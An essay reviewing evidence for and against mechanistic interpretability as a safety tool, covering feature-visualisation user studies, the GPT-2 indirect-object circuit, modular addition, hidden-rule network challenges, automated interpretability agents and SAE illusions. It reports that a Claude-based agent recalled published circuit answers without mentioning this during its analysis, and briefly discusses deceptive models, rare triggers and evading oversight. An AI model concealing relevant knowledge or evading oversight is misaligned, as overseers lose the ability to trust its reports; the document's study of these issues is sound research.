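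This somewhat weakens the cherry-picking charge. If visualisations had helped people only with the showcase units, accuracy on random units would have been close to 50 per cent, but it was far above that. The choice of showcase units therefore exaggerated how clear the images usually look much more than it exaggerated how well people can use them.

I would not put much weight on the null result, though. Nine hand-picked units and ten participants give only 90 answers for each kind of reference, compared with 360 for the random units. If we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. All nine hand-picked units also came from one type of branch in the network, whereas the random ones came from four.

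The result is also a problem for the method's defenders, because if the clearest images are hardly more useful than random ones, their clarity is weak evidence that a viewer has understood the unit. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and that they didn't know how the participants had done it. People reported relying on colours, edges, repeated patterns and small shapes. Explaining a circuit requires knowing what its units detect, and someone can match a brown, rounded reference to a brown, rounded photograph without knowing that.

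Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, since participants were judging photographs. The researchers reply that the aim is mostly to explain how units behave on natural inputs, which seems a reasonable answer for that purpose. But an auditor who worries about inputs unlike anything in the training data might still want synthetic images, because they are not limited to what a dataset contains, and the experiment doesn't test that use.

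The synthetic images also almost always produced activations about ten times as large as photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early, at the level that strongly activating photographs reach, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful. Visualisations seem to become legible only once the unit's activation is far outside its usual range.

### Causes and things that merely accompany them

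In one example, the 2017 team visualised a unit, saw cats, foxes and cars, and confirmed the reading with dataset exemplars. Casper thought the cars looked more like pool tables. He also asked why researchers shouldn't just use the exemplars if they were going to check the visualisation against them anyway.

*Feature Visualization* answers that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Nearly every photograph that activates it will also contain a dog's nose and ears, so a person looking at the exemplars may conclude that it detects dogs' faces. An optimised image doesn't need a nose or ears, because adding them wouldn't raise the activation. When a commenter put this argument to him, Casper accepted that visualisations can add something to exemplars. He had never heard anyone claim that visualisations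 were simply better, and he thought there was a good case for using both. He still wanted more testing on tasks and less reliance on intuition.

The penalties weaken this argument somewhat. The 2017 article arranges the methods on a spectrum by the strength of the penalty. Optimisation with no penalty avoids misleading correlations but produces noise. Stronger penalties make the images more realistic but bring back the risk of misleading correlations, until at the far end one is searching a dataset. The readable images lie in between, so they have lost part of the protection against misleading correlations that is supposed to justify them.

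Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that feature visualisations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. Someone who understands this should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the unit's activation. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different area. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. The participants were 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers.

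Accuracy was 68 per cent with feature visualisations and 60 per cent with no reference images. People can beat chance without references because a patch over the main object in a photograph is more likely to matter than a patch over the sky. Visualisations did improve accuracy, but other kinds of reference image did about as well, at 66 to 67 per cent. These included ordinary photographs, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. If the argument that visualisations isolate causes were correct, people should have done better on this task with them than with the other images.

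In one condition, which also bears on Casper's concession, participants saw five photographs and four feature visualisations together, which is roughly how careful researchers use them. They did no better than participants who saw only one kind of image. The combination might still help experts who spend several hours with it, but the two researchers who took the test themselves, knowing its design, also found no method clearly superior.

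The test may be too coarse to settle the 2017 claim in *Feature Visualization*, which concerned distinctions such as that between an eye and the fur around it. A large square hides both, so participants could answer correctly without knowing which one the unit needed. A finer intervention, such as editing out only the eye, might reveal a benefit of the visualisations that the squares conceal.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

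All of this evidence comes from InceptionV1, which is small and old. Units in newer networks might be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so it might have less need to pack several features into each, and a network trained on more data might rely on features closer to those people use.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine vision models with the two-photograph task. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) and 89 million, and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. The researchers drew units at random, 84 per model in the main design, and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. None of the models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder.

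People scored around 80 per cent on every model with photographs as references, and lower with feature visualisations on every model tested with them. The researchers left out visualisations for vision transformers, a newer family of networks, because there was no generally accepted way to make them. People did noticeably better with visualisations of one model than with those of most others. Its developers had trained it to resist adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a network, and this training seems to make optimised images less noisy. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for that model.

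Results were more worrying when participants had to judge less extreme photographs. Borowski's team had warned that accuracy might fall with these, since their own test used only the most and least activating ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried this with two models, taking the photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. These are still extreme, since only about 500 photographs in a collection of 50,000 would activate the unit more strongly. Yet accuracy with feature visualisations dropped close to chance, and accuracy with example photographs also fell sharply.

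Some drop was inevitable, because a weaker response often means that the feature is less visible in the image. The researchers considered whether they had made the task unfair by choosing photographs that activated the unit for some other reason. They argued that they had not, because the distribution of activations was smooth and had a single peak, with no separate one at the high end. This makes a sudden change in what the unit responds to less likely, but a unit that responds to two unrelated things could also produce a single peak. Units that were easy with the most strongly activating images did not reliably stay easy in the harder versions.

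Of the human studies, this one seems to me the most damaging to the case for using visualisations in safety audits. People scored 82 per cent in the original experiment when units were responding about as strongly or as weakly as they ever do. An auditor watching a unit during normal use will mostly see responses in between.

Defenders of circuits-style interpretability can reply that single units were never the right thing to visualise. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes that features line up with individual units. If larger networks represent features as directions across many units, those directions could be getting easier to interpret even if the units are not. The finding therefore counts against reading large models one unit at a time, but provides little evidence about the features of a sparse autoencoder.

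### What the most activating image leaves open

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ask when a feature visualisation guarantees that someone can predict a unit's activation. Suppose the method works perfectly and gives a viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. She could predict the activation on any other image by guessing halfway between the two values. This is a poor strategy, but its error is never more than half the range. The researchers prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error unless she already knows a great deal about the unit.

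An example with a single pixel shows why. Let $x$ be its brightness, from 0 to 1, and compare two units:

$f(x) = x^{100}, \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1-x)^{100}$

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, when the pixel is black and their highest, 1, when it is white, so their feature visualisations are identical. But at mid-grey, where $x = 0.5$, the first unit's activation is almost 0 and the second's is almost 1. The viewer can't tell from the visualisations whether a unit's activation at mid-grey is closer to the top or the bottom of the range, and any prediction she makes will be wrong by about 0.5 or more for one of the units.

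Their theorem extends this to neural networks generally, including those trained in the ordinary way. As the example shows, knowing that the activation never falls as the inputs rise doesn't help. The guarantee holds only under very strong assumptions, such as that the unit has a single input and its activation is a straight-line function of that input. If the viewer knows that activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next, she can at least tell whether an image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

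The theorem is about the worst case, so it's compatible with people getting 82 per cent of answers right. Real units may be much easier to predict than $x^{100}$. The theorem also assumes that the viewer has only the two extreme images, whereas the curve-detector studies used photographs from every level of activation. It therefore does little to undermine exploratory work. It matters more for verification, because a person who knows which image activates a unit most still needs other evidence to conclude that nothing else activates it.

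Geirhos and colleagues also looked at what happens inside an ordinary network when it processes a visualisation. If a picture shows what makes the "cat" unit in the last layer activate, it should presumably set off many of the same earlier units as a photograph of a cat. They measured this in InceptionV1, layer by layer, by correlating the activations that different images produce:

$s = \dfrac{\rho_{vis} - \rho_{diff}}{\rho_{same} - \rho_{diff}}$

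Here $\rho_{same}$ is the typical correlation between two photographs from the same class, $\rho_{diff}$ is the correlation between photographs from different classes, and $\rho_{vis}$ is the correlation between a photograph and the visualisation for its class. For the cat class, a score of 1 means the network processes the visualisation as it would another cat photograph, while a score of 0 means the visualisation has no more in common with a cat photograph than a picture of a pizza does.

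Through the first two-thirds of the network, the score was roughly 0. It rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, and recommend using them to form hypotheses and never to confirm them. (They also showed that someone with access to a model can make its visualisations display almost anything while hardly changing how it handles photographs.)

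The measurement is striking, but the conclusion goes a little further than it warrants. Optimised images have such strange colours and fine textures that they would be expected to differ from photographs in the earliest layers, and the researchers allow for that. The difference is more of a problem in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. But even there, an image could activate the cat unit by an unusual route and still contain something relevant to the unit. Borowski's participants did get useful information from such images. The check also covers only units in the last layer, where the processing of a visualisation can diverge from that of a photograph across the whole network. A visualisation of a curve detector a few layers from the pixels has far fewer layers in which to diverge.

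### Moving back towards photographs

Later researchers have tried to repair the method. One attempt, MACO, fixes part of the image's frequency content to match that of a typical photograph. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares MACO with *Feature Visualization*'s method on a version of the occlusion task, so at least some newer methods are now tested on prediction as well as appearance. But *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that both methods still gave repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on modern networks, and that the images became harder to interpret as the models grew. This fits what Casper saw in Microscope.

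Their alternative starts with a set of real images that strongly activate the unit. It records the range of activations these images produce in earlier layers, then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than maximising the unit's activation. A picture tiled with forty dogs' eyes would produce far too many high values, so the method discourages it. The researchers report that their results were easier to understand than those of earlier methods, including in a study with human participants, but concede that all the methods, including theirs, have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

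The method partly answers the complaint about processing paths, because it explicitly pushes the image's internal activations towards those of photographs. But this brings back the problem that optimisation was meant to solve. If most photographs of birds' beaks also contain grass, an image that imitates them may contain grass too. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit they are studying, which should remove the grass. If that works reliably, it would be a good answer to Casper's question about why anyone needs more than the exemplars. A study could test this by giving people either the synthetic image or the photographs behind it, and comparing how well they predict the unit's behaviour when its activation is far below its maximum.

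## Toy tasks, human labour and scale

A perfectly fair sample of explained circuits would still be little comfort if they were all easy. Casper's charge about toy tasks can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. The circuits that researchers have explained in detail perform tasks that a person could program.
2. People train neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program.
3. Researchers find a mechanism largely by guessing the program and then looking for it in the network.

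If all this is right, success so far is weak evidence that anyone could read the mechanism behind a dangerous behaviour.

The claim that nobody could program the task applies more to whole tasks than to their parts. Nobody can write rules for recognising every car, but the car unit in InceptionV1 combines windows and wheels in a way that is easy to program. Circuits-style researchers are betting that hard tasks break down into many easy steps like this one.

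### The indirect object in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a real language model rather than one built for the experiment. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers made such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences.

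They proposed that the model works roughly like this:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

GPT-2 small is a transformer, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its 144 attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the circuit, one group of heads detects at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Another group moves that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover heads attend less to John. The Name Mover heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output.

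The team found these groups by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced the signal along one path with the signal from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated. If the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" then shrank a lot, the path mattered. The finished circuit has 26 heads.

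Casper found a sentence that the three steps get wrong. Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model has to name the person Bob then gives roller skates to. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the algorithm discards both and outputs "Alice". GPT-2 small correctly answered "Charlie" when Casper tried it, so the model must have some other way of completing such sentences that the circuit doesn't explain.

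One sentence can't show how much the model relies on that other mechanism, and Wang and colleagues had only claimed to explain sentences from their templates. They had also run a similar test, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names were repeated. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The explanation had therefore successfully predicted a weakness on inputs outside the templates. But the model was still right about 77 per cent of the time, even though the three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues said they didn't fully understand what happens in these cases, and that someone could have found the examples without the circuit.

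The researchers chose the task because it was linguistically meaningful and had an interpretable algorithm. That is a sensible way to choose a first case, but Casper objects to it, and an auditor can't choose a behaviour because its algorithm is interpretable.

### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers trained on modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 113 as the fixed number, 100 + 20 gives 7. A programmer could write this in one line of code, but the network learned a much stranger method.

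It represents each number $a$ as an angle, $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$, where $k$ is a whole number. It then adds two angles using trigonometric identities such as

$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$

A full turn of the circle returns to the start, as on a clock, so the network needs no separate step to compute the remainder. It does this for several values of $k$ and gives the highest score to the answer whose angles fit best. The researchers checked this explanation against the weights and activations, and tested it by ablating particular frequencies. Casper agreed that they had left little room for doubt.

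This is a good reply to the claim that researchers only find programs they have already guessed, because few people would have thought of adding numbers with cosines. But the researchers knew exactly what function the network was computing, and mathematicians had long had the tools to describe it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, because not all of them have such an algorithm. Even for addition, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work had found that different training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms. Three years after Nanda's paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still investigated exactly how a network uses these features to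 add.

### Two networks with hidden rules

In February 2023 Casper set a test in which researchers could not choose the problem. He trained two small networks on labels generated by rules he kept secret, and asked people to recover the rules and explain how the networks worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn took up both challenges. Each challenge took them about 24 working hours, plus a few days for further tests and writing up.

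The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule labelled an image 1 if it was very close to or very far from a particular picture of a "1", and 0 otherwise. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the pair describe a layer of 200 neurons, of which 48 detected the "1", 31 detected its negative, and 121 did nothing useful. If either group of detectors fired strongly enough, the network output 1.

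The rule they wrote down looks different from Casper's. He measured distance by adding up the differences between pixels, whereas they multiplied the pixels of the two images together after subtracting a half from each pixel of the "1". But if $x_i$ is a pixel of the input, between 0 and 1, and each pixel $c_i$ of the "1" is either 0 or 1, then

$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\,(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$

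The first sum on the right is a constant, so the two rules are nearly equivalent. Their rule matched the network's labels 96.2 per cent of the time. When they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that their explanation treated as equivalent, 93 to 94 per cent of the labels stayed the same.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. However, he regretted giving out the picture of the "1" as a hint, because it let one person find the rule just by playing with the model. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

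The second network, a one-layer transformer, took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule was an untidy program with square roots, thresholds and a repeating pattern. The network had learned to label 98.6 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly, but *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the pair's post on this network, argues that it had not learned the program. To a good approximation, it answered 1 for inputs $x$ and $y$ when two conditions held:

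$u(x) + v(y) > s \quad\text{and}\quad p(x) + q(y) > t$

$u$, $v$, $p$ and $q$ are just tables of stored numbers, and $s$ and $t$ are thresholds. The four tables have 456 entries in total and reproduce about 91.5 per cent of the network's answers. The network had memorised the shape of the labelled regions in compressed form and filled in the gaps from nearby points.

Casper declared the challenge solved, "with an asterisk". He concluded that hand-picked problems had encouraged a harmful belief that, deep down, networks learn programs. If networks mostly interpolate between examples, researchers shouldn't expect to find tidy algorithms like the one for modular addition, and attempts to understand realistic models thoroughly will make little progress.

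Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wanted to know what the model was doing, and they didn't think Casper's program would help them predict it any better, so they did not regard missing it as a loss. This seems right for auditing, since an auditor needs the model's mechanism, not the rule behind its training data. Casper's broader conclusion also goes beyond two small networks, one of which did have a coherent mechanism that was easy to explain.

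He still has a point about explaining a network when there is no algorithm to find. Four tables are manageable for a network with two inputs. But if a model has memorised the shape of a far more complicated set of situations, an accurate explanation might be mostly tables, and a reader would learn little from them about situations they don't cover.

Casper said that future challenges should not be toys. A commenter replied that toy problems take few resources and let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time and develop immature methods. Researchers still use the format. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small networks trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence. The network in Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* comes with all its weights but outputs 0 for almost every input, and its designers weren't sure at first that anyone could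 solve it. It is still a puzzle, but it is closer to a model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger, because ordinary testing reveals almost nothing.

### Who comes up with the hypotheses

Two researchers can spend 24 hours on a tiny network, but the same approach isn't practical for a model with billions of weights. DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find components involved in a single task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

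Casper thinks the bottleneck is coming up with hypotheses. Filan questioned his comparison with getting a computer to write programs, because an interpretability researcher can see all the weights. Casper agreed that the problem is then closer to translating from one programming language into another, which is also hard. Filan also suggested that tools might establish useful facts without a full translation. A type checker, for instance, can find certain errors in a program without any information about what the program is for. Casper liked the idea but couldn't think of good examples for networks that had already been trained.

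Circuit-discovery programs have since automated parts of the work by searching for the components that matter for a task, but finding the components doesn't explain what they do. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, found clear differences between them and took this as evidence of real progress. It also warned that studying the same tasks can lead to methods that only suit a narrow range of inputs, so it included two tasks, out of four, whose circuits nobody had studied. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues turned the benchmark into an open competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

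Language models can supply some of those explanations. Researchers commonly show a language model the text that activates a neuron or SAE feature and ask it to describe the pattern, though a person still decides which experiments to run. Interpretability agents also design the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained, including the one for indirect objects. To work out what each component did, the agent proposed hypotheses and tested them on sentences it wrote, making about 14 tool calls per component. Another language model then compared its answers with the published ones.

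The agent was competitive with the experts but didn't consistently match them. It also did no better overall than a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single step. Some of the disagreements may have been due to mistakes by the experts. They had labelled one head as attending to the previous token, but when the researchers checked 150 passages, the previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of them.

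Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that didn't rely on published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well a system had grouped heads, with higher scores being better.

| Circuit | Experts | Agent (average) | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.28 |
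| Tracking objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.24 |

The agent beat random grouping on both circuits but did much worse than the experts, and the gap was wider on the larger model. An agent built on a newer model might do better.

A more awkward problem with the test is that Claude may have already known some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It had never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. The agent can't have relied on memory alone, since its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of its experimental results. For the task of tracking objects in boxes, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. Haklay and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of well-studied behaviours, which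 leaves few hypotheses to choose from.

Casper's objection about labour is weaker than it was in 2023, when he said that automating hypotheses was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise. His objection about toy tasks has weakened much less, because an agent that can guess the answer without looking inside the model hasn't shown that it could find a mechanism nobody would guess.

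### Whether a short explanation exists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that even if automation removed the labour problem, there might still be no explanation that a person could understand. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour by a factor of about a billion, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, it would suggest that the model could have been far simpler in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

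Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a summary made shorter by leaving things out will omit the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often arise.

Part of this argument is hard to dispute, because an explanation that lets someone work out everything a model will do is itself a program for doing what the model does, so it can't be shorter than the shortest such program. But nobody knows how long that program is for a large language model, and the size of the weights file gives only an upper limit. The transformer that learned modular addition, for example, had a much shorter description than its weights. A paragraph is also a strange standard for an explanation, since engineers maintain programs with millions of lines of code, more than any of them could hold in mind, by reading the part they need and relying on summaries of the rest.

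Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, concluding that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include feature visualisations, interpretability work on the Chinchilla language model, and sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. They also cite saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that these maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.

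That claim is too strong, because the list includes only failures. It omits successes such as the curve detectors and modular addition, so it is as selective as a paper that shows only its best units. The failures of saliency maps are also weak evidence about circuits, since saliency maps don't attempt to describe a network's internal steps. The record better supports Casper's narrower charge that useful tools are lacking.

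The authors prefer to study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of individual molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, and according to the essay, his group has used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The authors also point out that models often behave much the same after someone removes whole layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than their organisation.

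This avoids explaining every component, but someone has to decide which property to look for. A search for honesty could miss a dangerous tendency that nobody had thought to name, and revealing such tendencies was one purpose of a full list of features. The approach also differs less from mechanistic work than the essay suggests, since an SAE feature is also a pattern across many neurons.

### Predictions that require running the model

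*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 post by Peter S. Park, questions whether interpretability can help predict how advanced AI systems will behave. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future, so the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Astronomers can predict where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists generally can't do this for an ecosystem because too many parts interact. Park thinks an advanced AI system acting in the world will be more like the ecosystem. Reading its circuits would then not let researchers predict its behaviour without running it, especially in untested situations. Coarse models could still make reliable predictions, but only about a narrow range of things.

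Several commenters pointed out that safety may only require coarse predictions. Erik gave the example of AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Another commenter, Beth, said that the argument would also apply to people, who are complicated too, yet we predict a good deal about them from their goals and habits. Park agreed with her about people but thought that deceptive intent would probably be a fine-grained property of a model's internals, and so hard to predict from them.

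Irreducibility in the strict sense doesn't rule out useful guarantees. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, often the only practical way to predict a pattern is to run it. Yet it follows from the rules, without running anything, that the effects of changing one cell can spread by at most one square per step. Whether neural networks have limits that are equally easy to find is an open question.

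Park recommends testing the system under secure conditions instead. As Erik put it, testers would then have to fool a deceptive model into thinking it had a real opportunity to misbehave.

### When a small part of the model might be enough

Beren, a commenter with a background in neuroscience, gave the most promising answer to both kinds of pessimism. If a model is modular, researchers might need to understand only the parts that plan and evaluate outcomes, and not, for example, how it represents chairs. Such an explanation could be short even if a complete one would be very long, and researchers could use it to learn what the model is trying to do without predicting each action.

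This answer works for flagging a model as dangerous, since an auditor who found a mechanism for evading oversight in the model wouldn't need to explain the rest of it.

It works less well when she wants to conclude that no such mechanism exists, because she then has to know that she has examined every part that could matter. The indirect-object circuit shows how easily she could be wrong about this. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they knocked out all the Name Mover heads, but the gap between the scores for the two names shrank by only 5 per cent because other heads, which did not normally do this job, took over.

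The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18 per cent, for a task that takes three lines to describe. Wang and colleagues give a lower figure, 1.1 per cent of the model, because they count each head separately at every token where it could act. If planning or deception involves as large a share of the heads in a modern model, the part that matters for safety may be too big for anyone to interpret.

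## Convincing explanations that are false

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks convincing on the data researchers have examined but is wrong about the network. Sometimes the data are too narrow, so the explanation fits every example the researchers saw but fails on others. Sometimes the method finds structure in anything, even a network that has learned nothing. And sometimes several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and researchers report the one they happened to find. These causes need different remedies. For example, collecting more text won't fix a method that finds patterns in noise.

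### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a single neuron in the language model BERT can seem to respond to different things depending on the dataset used to study it. They ran each dataset's sentences through the model and read the ten that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked what a particular song means, which suggested that the neuron detects song titles or questions of that form. But the top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages reported events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

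The researchers then tested 25 random neurons. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-ranked sets, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

This happens because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where nearby sentences tend to be alike. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most are at the far edge of a dataset's region in one direction, so they are close together and usually have something in common. Similarly, the ten northernmost restaurants in Italy might all serve Alpine food and the ten northernmost in Japan might all serve crab, even though "north" doesn't mean Alpine food or crab.

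Some neurons did track something more general. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a given word became steadily more common as a neuron's activation rose. It did for 13.4 per cent of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 11.3 per cent in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 3.0 per cent in both. If the two datasets were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 1.5 per cent, so some meaning was shared between them, though far less than either dataset alone suggested.

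Circuits-style researchers can fairly reply that they already expected single neurons to be polysemantic. But the annotators also found patterns for 82 per cent of random directions in the space, slightly more often than for neurons, which is more troubling. Even when a neuron's top ten sentences are alike, then, that is almost no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

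SAE features are supposed to be better units than neurons, and researchers often use a language model to score how interpretable the features are. The language model describes what a feature responds to, then uses that description to judge whether the words marked in other passages are the ones that activated the feature. The more often it judges correctly, the higher the feature's score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of them with random weights. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control condition that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

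The control suggests what was going on. Even in a random network, a word normally has the same vector each time it appears, so the text's own structure enters the network intact. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features of the text and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$Wx = (WD)z$

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can recover them from the random network's activations, and its features will be real, but they are features of the text and tell us nothing about what the network learned. (The nonlinear steps complicate this. In small simulations, random networks seemed to preserve such structure and may even have increased it.)

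Defenders of SAEs replied that this was already known. Anthropic had included a random-weight control in its first SAE paper, in 2023. Many of the features it found in the random model responded to a single token, such as "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The automatic scores also clearly separated that paper's trained one-layer model from the random one. Work on chess-playing transformers likewise found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks.

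Heap and colleagues largely agree about the features. In their random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few at any layer depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They criticize the average score, which is high for single-token features because a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

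Trained models yield features that random ones don't, but the usual automatic score can fail to show the difference. The scores distinguished trained from random networks fairly well in small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This is a problem for auditors, who will need automatic scores most when a model is too large to inspect by hand.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same criticism to any method that produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It recommends testing each finding against the alternative hypotheses it is supposed to rule out.

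In one experiment, probes trained to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive did far better than guessing at every layer. But at no layer did they do significantly better than the same kind of probe trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A probe can evidently pick up a lot about sentiment from which words are present, even after a random network has mixed them together.

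The same kind of test can also support a finding. Another experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. A probe on the model's word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, so much of the geographic information was present before the network's layers processed the vectors. Passing the vectors through randomised layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The real model's last layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, which suggests that they learned some geography in training. The test kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else to measure what the later layers add. Randomising the whole model would have tested whether training mattered at all.

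### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Even when a network has certainly learned something, the evidence may not determine what. The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A program could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A":

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
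| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two programs agree on all four possible inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs can be used to tell them apart. But their intermediate steps differ. When A and B are both 1, "A or B" and "A and B" are both on, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both off. Someone who could see those steps would know which program was running.

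A neural network doesn't label its steps, though. Consider a network with two hidden neurons:

$h_1 = A + B, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$

The neuron $h_1$ outputs 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are on. To describe it as a logical step, a researcher has to decide which values count as "on". It computes "A or B" if 1 and 2 both count, and "A and B" if only 2 counts. In this network she can reject "A and B", because $h_2$ already computes that, and two neurons that both compute "A and B" could not distinguish one active input from none. With more neurons, she can reject fewer interpretations this way.

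Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network trained on exclusive-or, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every subnetwork and found 85 that compute the function perfectly on their own. Each of these had an average of 536 ways to label its neurons as logical steps that matched their activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

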